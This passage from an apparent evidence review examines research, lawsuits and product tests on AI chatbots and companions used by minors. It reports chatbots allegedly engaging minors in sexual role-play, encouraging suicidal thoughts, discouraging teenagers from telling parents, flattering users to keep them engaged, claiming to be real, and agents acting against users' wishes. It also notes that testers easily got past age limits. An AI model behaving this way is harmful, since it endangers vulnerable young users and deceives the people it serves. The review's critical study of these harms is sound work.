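Researchers have followed adult users for longer. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. It used two measures, and they gave different answers:

- On a single question about emotional isolation, people whose use of social chatbots increased later became lonelier.
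- On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

Both could be true. Someone might feel more isolated without losing any friends, and a single question may pick up a change in mood that a broader scale averages out. But a single question is also more prone to random error, and the researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The broader scale, which is the better measure, supports the idea that loneliness leads to chatbot use, while only the single question supports the idea that chatbot use leads to loneliness.

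Even a year of data cannot exclude other causes, such as a divorce that leads someone first to a chatbot and later to loneliness.

Randomised trials deal with this problem, but they have been short. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a 2025 study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants either typed or spoke with a version that had a neutral or expressive voice, and they were given personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. At first, people who used the voice versions seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than a free choice did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

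The most widely repeated result of that trial is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Participants were randomly assigned a way of using ChatGPT and topics to discuss, but not an amount of time to spend on it, so this result is a correlation with the same possible explanations as one from a survey. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it could not test whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

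A smaller trial, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), did make that comparison. Researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. They found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. If the groups were of equal size, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so a large average effect within three weeks is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

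Some participants may have responded differently from the average. Those who wanted social connection tended to see the companion as more human-like, and people who saw it that way reported that it had more influence on their dealings with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. That counts against the idea that AI companions are addictive for everybody, though people assigned a companion for a study may become less attached than people who seek one out.

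*The Rise of AI Companions*, the Stanford study of Character.AI users, examined people who choose a companion for themselves and measured companionship in three ways. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) gives the results for more than 1,000 users. Just under 12 per cent named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, and 50 per cent described a chatbot with a word such as friend or partner. Users sought emotional or social support in more than 80 per cent of the transcripts the team reviewed. The users who donated transcripts may differ from the other users.

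Users with few friends or relatives to confide in had lower well-being if they used the chatbots intensively, as did users who disclosed more sensitive information. Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, said that many people "actually feel more lonely" when they use chatbots in this way. The correlations are consistent with chatbot use making people lonelier, but they are equally consistent with isolated and unhappy people using chatbots more intensively and having more painful things to disclose.

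### Evidence of benefit

Most young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice say it helps. The vast majority of those in the RAND survey said so, according to Puresource News. In the survey by Bickham and colleagues, 59 per cent of American and Brazilian teenagers said advice from AI had helped them make informed decisions. More than half of the teenagers in all three countries surveyed had also asked parents or peers about the same topics, so for many the chatbot was an additional source of advice.

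Advice that users find helpful may not improve their health, and they may like it because it agrees with them. According to The Jed Foundation, Surgo Health found that people often felt relief right after using AI, but this did not consistently lead to a good experience over time. People who used AI instead of other care were more likely to have neutral or negative experiences than those who also had other support. People without other support tend to have harder problems, which could explain some of the difference.

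The strongest evidence of a health benefit comes from Woebot, an automated program based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which reduced depressive symptoms in college students after two weeks, according to UMass Chan Medical School. But Woebot was designed to teach people to manage their thoughts and moods, while Character.AI and Replika offer a relationship, so the result is no evidence that they have the same benefit. College students are also mostly adults, so the result may not apply to children.

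The effect of a chatbot also depends on what it replaces. Four in ten American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services, according to figures that AJMC cites. For them, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* covers an article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* by Thao Ha and colleagues at Arizona State University. Ha and colleagues suggest that rural, disabled and LGBTQ teenagers might gain most from easy access to information. They also think that a well-designed chatbot could help a teenager reflect and then send them back to other people.

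In Common Sense Media's survey, 39 per cent of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. The figure was 48 per cent among those who were also lonely at least some of the time. The survey did not establish whether the information was suitable or whether anyone used it. Some of the children who received no such information may not have needed it.

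Another possible benefit is practice. Forty per cent of the children who used AI had rehearsed conversations or social skills with it, and those who found it hard to make friends did so more often. A shy 13-year-old might rehearse an apology with a chatbot and then make it in person, or might find rehearsing so much easier that they never apologise in person. Nobody has measured how often each outcome occurs.

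### What researchers have not yet studied

The main gap is research that follows the same minors over time. Ha and colleagues describe two ways chatbots might harm adolescents' relationships. Teenagers might talk to AI instead of having difficult conversations with friends, partners and parents, and so miss the practice. They might also come to expect other people to be as available and agreeable as a chatbot. Both ideas are plausible, and some of the teenagers who advised the researchers recognised them from their own lives. But either harm would develop over months or years, so a one-time survey or a three-week trial with adults could not detect it.

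Ha is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study of how digital interactions affect relationships, mental health and school results. The study will collect data from their phones rather than rely on their memory. It may include few adolescents who use a chatbot in place of a partner, because it covers digital life in general and only recruits adolescents in relationships. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey with new groups of children. This will show whether children's habits change overall, but not what happens to a lonely child who starts using a companion.

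Kim and colleagues randomised the order in which adolescents read two conversations, but no published trial of comparable quality has had minors use companions for weeks and then measured their loneliness or friendships. About 800 adolescents, half using a relational chatbot and half a plainer one, would be enough to give such a trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in loneliness of a fifth of a standard deviation. Suicidal behaviour, like aggressive solicitation, is too rare for a trial of that size to measure well.

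The harder problem is that a trial must not expose adolescents to a product that researchers suspect of harming them. Comparing a company's existing chatbot with a more cautious version, among adolescents who already use the chatbot, would add little risk. Such a trial would need the company's cooperation, as the trial of warnings on Pigg Party did.

Products also change faster than studies of them appear. Character.AI, as Robb notes, stopped offering open-ended chat to minors in November 2025 after lawsuits over suicides. Much of the survey evidence on teenagers and companions predates that change, and nobody has published a study of where its underage users went.

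## What lawsuits, case reports and product tests show about chatbots

Suicide is too rare for the surveys and trials of young chatbot users to measure, so most of what the public knows about the most serious harms comes from lawsuits. A lawsuit can reveal months of private conversation that no questionnaire would capture. But it starts as one side's account, and many suits end before a court has tested it.

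### The Garcia case against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that Setzer began using the app shortly after he turned 14 and that his mental health declined severely soon afterwards. She blamed the app's design, which she said passed a chatbot off as a real person and a lover.

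The chats that her lawyers made public include long romantic exchanges, some of them sexual, with a character based on a television series. At one point the character told Setzer not to hurt himself. In the last exchange he wrote about coming to it, without mentioning suicide, and it urged him to come. The records are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote to a 14-year-old, but weaker evidence of how the messages affected him. A decline after he started using the app fits Garcia's account, but it could also mean that he was already becoming unwell and turned to the app for comfort, as many distressed young people in the surveys do.

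Character Technologies said that it cared deeply about its users' safety, but it mainly argued that the case should be dismissed because the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers what its chatbots write. Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument for the time being on 21 May 2025, as The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) reports. She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage, according to an Associated Press story on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website. But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' words.

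Conway also ruled that Character.AI counts as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. This allowed Garcia to use product liability law, which holds manufacturers liable for unsafe designs. She dismissed a separate claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to the technology news site Futurism.

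A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so none of this settled what happened to Setzer. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman wrote that he expected the decision to bring more lawsuits, and that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope.

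In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won, so the settlement is poor evidence for or against Garcia's claims.

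The day after the parties told the court of their agreement, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, alleging that it had led children to harm themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes this as the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot.

### Raine and the other private suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and gave him information about methods of suicide. Their complaint quotes messages from ChatGPT as evidence for both allegations.

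OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the complaint. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown signs of suicide risk long before he used the chatbot, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. The company gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

Both accounts of the chats could be accurate. ChatGPT may have recommended help in a hundred replies and still written others that made him less likely to seek it. Neither the number of referrals nor the quoted messages show what the whole conversation was like. The order of the messages also matters, because a referral early in a long exchange may have little effect by the end. The public can't judge this without the full transcripts.

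In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August. Both orders are procedural and do not decide what caused any death.

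Most of the known lawsuits concern adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of them from the plaintiffs' own motion. Only two of the eight concern minors, who died at 16 and 17. Three others concern adults who died at 23, 26 and 48.

A more recent suit concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), a campaigning legal organisation that also helped bring the first cases against Character.AI, says he had no history of mental health problems. According to its press release, ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

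If that is right, it counts against the explanation that the teenager was already suicidal when he sought out the chatbot. It does not rule out that explanation, because adolescents can hide distress from their families, and finding no other cause does not show that the chatbot was one. The word "unprompted" is easier to check, because a complete transcript would show whether ChatGPT or the boy first raised the subject and how each continued it.

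### Why the cases give no rate

Some teenagers who use a chatbot would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Suppose that 10 million teenagers use one and that 7 in every 100,000 would die by suicide in a year without it, which is roughly the rate for American adolescents. Then 700 users would die by suicide that year, and many of them would leave behind conversations with the chatbot about their unhappiness, because unhappy people talk about it.

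Now suppose the chatbot raises the risk by a tenth. There would be 770 deaths, and nothing would distinguish the 70 additional ones from the rest. If the chatbot lowered the risk by a tenth, there would be 630 deaths, and the 70 people it had helped would not appear in any court file. A few dozen lawsuits are compatible with all three possibilities.

Lawyers also look for cases with damaging messages, a sympathetic victim and a company that can pay, and relatives can only come forward if they have found the chats. The same few organisations have brought many of the best-known suits, so the cases may resemble each other partly because the same people selected them. Nobody can therefore use these cases to work out how often chatbots harm minors, or which minors are most at risk.

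A single case can still prove, as a survey cannot, that a chatbot could do a particular harmful thing in ordinary use. When a transcript shows one giving a suicidal teenager dangerous information or advising him to keep quiet at home, that is enough to justify fixing the fault, even if it remains unclear whether he would otherwise have lived. Aircraft accident investigators similarly act on a single accident without waiting for an accident rate.

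### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They could in principle win on that charge without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

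To show harm, the complaints describe ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting with or failing to discourage violence and suicide. The states say that OpenAI made its models agreeable and had them imitate human emotion to keep people engaged and dependent. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

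The eight states that sued coordinated, hired the same lawyers and used long identical passages in their complaints, so their agreement adds little to the strength of any one complaint. Much of the material has nothing to do with minors, such as claims about tax advice and autonomous agents that act against their users' wishes. Florida sued separately in June over similar concerns, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims and could reach different conclusions.

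OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

Even if both figures are correct, they don't resolve the states' concern. If 95 per cent of teenage users spent 5 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 5 per cent spent three hours, the average would be just under 14 minutes. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it, and more than a third of the young AI users in Common Sense Media's survey had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI.

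The eight states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and stronger protections for users, and to award penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The suits are at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven. The suits may be most useful as evidence later, if the courts make OpenAI hand over internal records of what it knew.

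### Meta's internal guidelines

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal document of standards for its chatbots had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors, as Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* (2025) recounts. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the passages were mistakes that contradicted its policies and that it had removed them.

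Soon afterwards, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies, although the guidelines were Meta's alone. Their letter, summarised in the Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*, accused Meta of letting its chatbots flirt and act out romances with children, including eight-year-olds.

The people who build and train a chatbot use written standards to decide which replies to accept. A mistake in those standards can therefore affect every conversation, not just one. But the document cannot show how often Meta's chatbots flirted with children or whether any child was harmed.

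Meta's rule is more persuasive evidence alongside a test that the *Wall Street Journal* had run a few months earlier. A tester posing as a 14-year-old girl drew Meta's chatbot into sexually explicit role-play, according to Steyer (2025), in *Why AI ‘Companions’ Are Not Kids’ Friends*. The test result could have been a rare malfunction, and the rule might never have affected a real conversation, but together they make it hard to argue that the problem was only accidental or theoretical. The role-play went further than the "romantic or sensual" talk that Reuters quoted, so the rule may not fully explain it.

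The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into companion chatbots the following month. Because it can require companies to answer its questions, it could find out how common such conversations were, which reporters and testers outside the companies cannot.

### Tests of companion apps

In a product test, adults, often posing as minors, talk to a chatbot and record its replies. Common Sense Media tested Character.AI, Nomi and Replika this way with experts from Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford's medical school, and published the results in April 2025. Jim Steyer, the charity's head, describes chatbots that produced sexual content for supposed minors, claimed to be real, and readily agreed with users regardless of the potential harm. They also failed to recognise testers who were acting out a crisis, and gave dangerous advice to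 some who showed signs of mania or psychosis. The apps' age limits and teenage settings were easy to get around.

Steyer gives examples of these failures without saying how many attempts each one took. The number matters because a tester who keeps trying will eventually find a failure in almost any chatbot. If 1 conversation in 100 goes badly, a tester who holds 300 has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. A report that included only the failures would make the chatbot look far worse than it usually is.

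By the same arithmetic, a teenager who talks to that chatbot every day for a year has about a 97 per cent chance of at least one bad conversation, if the failures are independent. A low failure rate is therefore not reassuring in a product meant for daily companionship. A fair test would report how often a safeguard fails and how hard the tester had to push to make it fail, since some teenagers also push hard.

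Steyer used the findings to argue that nobody under 18 should use AI companions, and he welcomed a California bill to ban them for children. His organisation therefore both tests these products and campaigns for rules about them. Publishing the prompts and replies would let others check whether its campaigning affected its judgements.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features that switch on for users known or suspected to be between 13 and 17. Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, had tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, and it repeated the prompts after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

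Some protections worked. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. This shows that a company can make a widely used chatbot refuse sexual role-play with minors much more dependably than Meta's chatbot and the companion apps did in 2025 tests.

The Institute and OpenAI disagree about three other protections:

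| Protection | Test result | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents | No alerts from more than a dozen new linked accounts, even after explicit talk of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating | Much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours |
| Referral to crisis support | Missing in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it necessary | Its own, larger data show that under-18s saw hotline information more often during the period |
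| Detecting minors who registered as adults | No account moved to the teen version, even after the tester claimed to be 13 | Detection relies on several signals and can take two weeks, with some extra protection meanwhile |

Although the sample is small, chance is unlikely to explain why none of the 13 accounts triggered an alert. If the system sent an alert in half of such cases, it would miss 13 in a row only about once in 8,000 attempts. The main uncertainty is whether the alerts had been switched on.

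The testers did receive alerts from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. But these older accounts had also had time to finish linking, so the result fits OpenAI's explanation too. A linking delay of several hours would leave families without alerts for part of the first day, whereas a system that needs weeks of history could miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time.

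OpenAI told the Associated Press that most of the testing "may have" ended before the controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), so the timing is uncertain. Testers could find out whether the controls work once active by linking new accounts, waiting a few days and then raising suicide for the first time.

OpenAI's figures on crisis referrals do not contradict the test, because the number of times teenagers see a hotline can rise even if a quarter of those who need one still don't see it. To answer the criticism, the company would have to report how many conversations called for a referral and how many of those received one. The Institute's one-in-four failure rate cannot be applied to real conversations, because its testers wrote the prompts and decided when a referral was needed. Real teenagers may express themselves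 more vaguely, which would make a crisis harder to detect, or the testers may have picked unusually difficult examples.

The argument over age detection is partly about what the feature should do. The Institute thinks a user who repeatedly says she is 13 should get the teen version, while OpenAI deliberately waits for more evidence. While it waits, children have weaker protections than they would in the teen version.

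The testers also found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person. OpenAI's published rules for users under 18 forbid it to claim consciousness or suggest that it has personal feelings for them. Meta's guidelines had permitted too much, but OpenAI's chatbot did not fully follow even strict rules, so judging a chatbot requires testing it, not just reading the company's policy.

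Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that the new teen version of ChatGPT did not behave very differently from the old version (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The Institute reports that some protections got worse after the launch. Repeating the same prompts gives much better evidence of a change than a single test, but OpenAI may have changed other parts of ChatGPT during the same weeks, so the teen version may not have caused the decline.

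The overall rating also reflects the Institute's standards. It required a 95 per cent success rate on five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three. A reader who wanted 90 or 99 per cent might judge the same replies differently. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests. That is a reason to suspect leniency towards OpenAI, but there is little sign of it in this report.

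### How quickly the results go out of date

A company can change a chatbot overnight without changing its name. Tech Justice Law's claims in the coordinated cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced. Raine died more than a year before ChatGPT for Teens existed, so we cannot tell from his conversations what the present version would say to a boy in his position. They are still relevant to whether OpenAI acted responsibly at the time.

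The 2025 tests of companion apps are also dated, especially for Character.AI, which has since closed open-ended chat to minors. Good results go out of date too. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play in the autumn of 2026, but that is evidence only about the version the Institute tested, and an update could weaken the refusal. The Institute can rerun the same prompts after each major change, which would catch such a failure sooner than a lawsuit could.

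## Which findings carry over to AI companions

Lawsuits and product tests have shown that a chatbot can fail a minor badly, but not how often this happens or to whom. Findings from the older research on online strangers can help fill that gap if four things are similar for chatbots: the young people involved, the route to harm, the opportunity for harm and the injury.

Two of these conditions pose problems across the findings. A chatbot replies at any hour, so it has more opportunity to influence a child than a stranger had. The older research also dealt mainly with sexual abuse, while the main fears about chatbots concern dependence, worsening distress and self-harm. A finding can still apply despite these differences if it mainly concerns something else, such as how closeness develops.

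| Finding about online strangers | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Young people with problems offline are most at risk | In part | They turn to chatbots more, but nobody has shown that chatbots harm them more |
| Sustained, intimate contact matters more than posted information | In part | The route runs through conversation, but intimacy alone may not do the harm |
| Knowing who they were talking to did not protect victims | Yes | People grow attached to chatbots they know are machines |
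| Secrecy and isolation intensify a relationship | In part | Chatbot use is very private, but the effect on minors is unknown |
| Adolescents, not young children, are the main group | No | Young children use chatbots too, and some toys contain them |
| Most perpetrators are people the victim knows | No | A chatbot conversation has no perpetrator in this sense |
| Most contacts with strangers end without harm | In part | Probably true of single conversations, but unknown for users over time |

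### Young people with problems offline

Young people who had earlier suffered abuse or other adversity were more likely to be harmed by people online. Young people in difficulty are also more likely than others to turn to chatbots for comfort. Ontario pupils who did so were more likely to feel isolated and to doubt that they mattered to others, according to the University of Ottawa. Among college students in Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health*, 18 per cent had used AI for their mental health, and those with more severe symptoms were more likely to have done so.

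Distress could be either a cause or a result of chatbot use. A British survey by the charity Internet Matters, which Neugnot-Cerioli cites, partly avoids this problem. It found that 35 per cent of children aged 9 to 17 felt that chatting with a chatbot was like talking to a friend, compared with 50 per cent of children who had special educational needs or a health condition requiring professional help. Chatbots don't cause conditions such as dyslexia or diabetes, so many of these children must have had their difficulties before they started using chatbots.

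Seeing a chatbot as a friend is not itself a harm, though. The psychologist Anne Maheux says in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that preliminary data suggest children with poor mental health may seek out AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse. Wolak and colleagues similarly suggested in 2008 that, for some abused young people, the internet might transmit an existing risk rather than create one.

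The route to harm also differs, because offenders seek out young people who respond to attention, while users choose their own chatbots. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) argues that chatbots may still amplify the risks for vulnerable young people, but notes that few researchers have examined how chatbots respond to this group.

The older findings on differences between boys and girls are a poor guide to AI companions. Girls received more solicitations than boys, but American boys are more likely than girls to see a chatbot as a potential friend. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025) expects companions to affect isolated, neurodivergent and distressed boys and young men most. The older research therefore helps identify who is likely to rely on a chatbot, but it does not yet help predict who will be harmed.

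### Intimacy, knowledge and secrecy

Talking to strangers about sex predicted solicitation better than posting personal information did. Wolak and colleagues explained that posting was a weak predictor because behaviour common to most people rarely predicts an uncommon event. The same applies to chatbots. Two-thirds of American children aged 9 to 17 have used one, so use alone cannot predict which few may come to serious harm.

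Parents and child-development experts also consider the pattern of a conversation when judging its risk. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), researchers showed both groups extracts from real conversations between young people and AI companions. Their judgements depended on how often the young person used the companion, whether the person or the AI was leading, the character's apparent age, and any history of trauma. Some participants noticed language that resembled grooming. The study collected opinions about risk and did not measure harm, but its findings fit the older evidence that a developing relationship matters more than a single disclosure.

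The evidence on personal conversation is mixed. Adults who used Character.AI intensively and disclosed more had lower well-being. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, people assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier but tended to be less dependent. Personal conversation may therefore do little harm unless it is combined with other factors, such as heavy use or a lack of other company.

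Most victims in the early arrest files knew that they were talking to an adult. Knowing this may still have protected others, because a girl who learned a man's age and logged off would not have become a case. The victims were not simply naive about the internet, either. Wolak and colleagues cite research in which 12- and 13-year-olds understood its social complexities about as well as adults did.

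Knowing that a chatbot is a machine has a similarly limited effect. Scientific American describes a Stanford study in which 90 per cent of students who used Replika considered it "humanlike". Knowledge does make some difference. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which people disclosed more and felt better supported when they believed the chatbot was a person. But people who seek out a companion app have usually already accepted that it is artificial.

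The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague therefore doubt that reminders will greatly reduce the risk for such users. They also think a badly timed reminder could deepen the distress of someone who is already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Their article is an opinion piece, and the possible harm is unproven. Older research gives better support to their doubt about the benefit, since it found that victims fell in love with men whose age they knew. This finding carries over because people can also become attached to AI companions.

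Secrecy helped relationships between groomers and minors become intense quickly. A chatbot conversation is private from the start. Bernstein points out in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* that social media involves other people, whereas a child can talk to a chatbot alone, so parents are less likely to find out.

Dohnány and colleagues, writing in *Nature Mental Health*, propose how isolation and attachment could reinforce each other. A chatbot that tends to agree may strengthen a vulnerable user's mistaken beliefs, making the relationship feel closer and leading the user to withdraw further from other people. This is a theory, and the 21-day trial of companions with adults found no average effect on human relationships. Chatbot conversations are less secret than they seem to users, because the company can usually read them. No outsider had similar access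 to most conversations between groomers and their victims.

### Younger children

Nearly all the victims in the first arrest study were teenagers, partly because younger children rarely talked to people online and were less interested in romance. Young children can now talk to chatbots, and they do not need to be interested in romance to use one that offers friendship. More than a third of American 9-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion. Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth* cites lower figures from other research, 20 per cent for preteens and 9 per cent for children aged 8 and 9. Even these figures include many children much younger than the typical grooming victim.

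Some younger children can use a chatbot without a phone or an account because it is built into a toy. In testimony to a US Senate committee, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein (2025) warned about chatbots in toys for infants and toddlers. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*, some children believe that such toys can think, have feelings and be their friends. A 4-year-old may not understand what a chatbot is, and even a 15-year-old who does may become attached to one.

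Older teenagers are still more likely to discuss their feelings with AI, and most of the known lawsuits over deaths of minors concern teenagers. But lawyers and families choose which cases to bring, and nobody has tested whether younger children suffer other kinds of harm. This age pattern is therefore no reason to leave young children out of research or protection.

### Familiar offenders and harmless contacts

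Most identified offenders in the surveys were people the victim knew, often a partner, classmate or relative. A chatbot may come to feel familiar to a child, but it isn't a person in her life who can corner her at school or pass her picture around the class. The finding still applies to offences by people, which continue alongside chatbot use. Parents who worried only about chatbots would overlook these offenders, just as parents who worried only about strangers did.

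Most sexual solicitations ended without serious distress. Most chatbot conversations probably also end without serious distress, and many are about homework. Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, says in the Children and Screens tip sheet that most young users of companions want entertainment or are curious about the technology.

That does not mean most users escape harm, because one user may hold hundreds of conversations. Dependence could also develop through conversations that are each harmless. Researchers can ask children whether a solicitation upset them, but a boy who gradually stopped seeing his friends would have no single event to report. No study has measured what share of young companion users come to harm over a year.

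### What is new about chatbots

Police can arrest an adult who grooms a child, and a conviction may deter others. A harmful chatbot reply usually has no individual offender behind it, though courts and regulators can act against the company. Researchers therefore have no arrest files to study to learn who the victims were and how the harm developed. The nearest equivalent is the companies' own conversation logs.

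Sexual assault by a groomer required a meeting, and the victim's absence sometimes alerted the family. Harm from a chatbot can happen without the minor leaving the bedroom. Even before chatbots, financial sextortion required no meeting, but it involves a demand for money that may prompt the victim to seek help. A user who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may never experience a comparable event that prompts them to seek help.

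The company also has a kind of control over its AI companion that no chat room operator had over strangers. An operator could remove a man who approached children but could not change what he wanted. The company trains the model, writes its instructions and can have software check each reply before the user sees it, though the model may still respond in ways the company did not intend.

Because many users talk to the same model, they are also exposed to the same flaws. Suppose a million minors each hold 20 conversations a month with one chatbot, and one conversation in 10,000 contains a serious failure, such as encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts. There would be 2,000 serious failures in 20 million conversations each month, or 24,000 failures a year. If the failures occur at random, each minor has about a 2.4 per cent chance of experiencing at least one in a year.

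Failures are unlikely to occur at random. Suppose they all occur in the 1 per cent of conversations in which the user is in distress. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, but 1 in 100 of the distressed conversations goes seriously wrong. A minor who has 20 such conversations in a month has an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure. The company could truthfully advertise a 99.99 per cent success rate while the users who most needed help faced 100 times the average risk.

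Such a flaw is also easy to miss. Testers who held 4,000 ordinary conversations would have only a one-in-three chance of seeing a failure, so they need to concentrate on dangerous subjects. But once the company finds the flaw, it can correct it for every user, whereas arresting one groomer does not stop the others. A change that removed nine-tenths of the failures would prevent 1,800 a month, though a bad update could add failures just as quickly.

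These numbers are assumptions, and a failure does not necessarily harm the user. Many users may ignore a bad reply, as many young people ignored solicitations.

Different companies' products can share a flaw too. Steyer reports that every companion app his organisation tested was excessively agreeable. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 messages about crises to five companion apps, and more than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky. The apps may share such flaws because their makers used similar training methods and had similar reasons to keep users satisfied. If so, a minor would gain little protection by switching apps.

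### Is the alarm about chatbots a panic?

Whether the alarm is exaggerated depends on how well the evidence supports its claims and proposed remedies. Today's warnings include several claims, and some are much better supported than others.

The 2025 Common Sense Media survey found that about three in four American teenagers had used AI companions, but it defined companions broadly enough to include some uses of ChatGPT. Live Science's *How AI companions are changing teenagers' behavior in surprising and sinister ways* uses this figure to say that about three in four have used apps such as Character.AI or Replika. As a claim about dedicated companion apps, that is exaggerated in much the same way as the claim that adults solicited one in five children.

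**Chatbots are not replacing friends for most teenagers, though they may be for some isolated ones.** In a survey reported by Live Science, one in five teenagers spent at least as much time with an AI companion as with real friends. Children and Screens' *Chatbots, AI Companions, and Youth* reports that nearly a third find conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with people. These are large minorities, but in a later survey only 5 per cent of children would take their feelings to a chatbot first. Nobody knows how teenagers' friendships will develop over several years.

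Transcripts from recent legal action contain dangerous chatbot replies to suicidal teenagers, but no court has established that a chatbot caused any of the deaths. Bernstein goes further, writing that the legal action "revealed" chatbots convincing children to harm themselves.

In 2025, there was strong evidence that chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with minors. Testers obtained such conversations from several products, and Meta's own guidelines allowed romantic conversations with minors. This is no longer true of every major chatbot, since ChatGPT refused explicit role-play in the 2026 tests.

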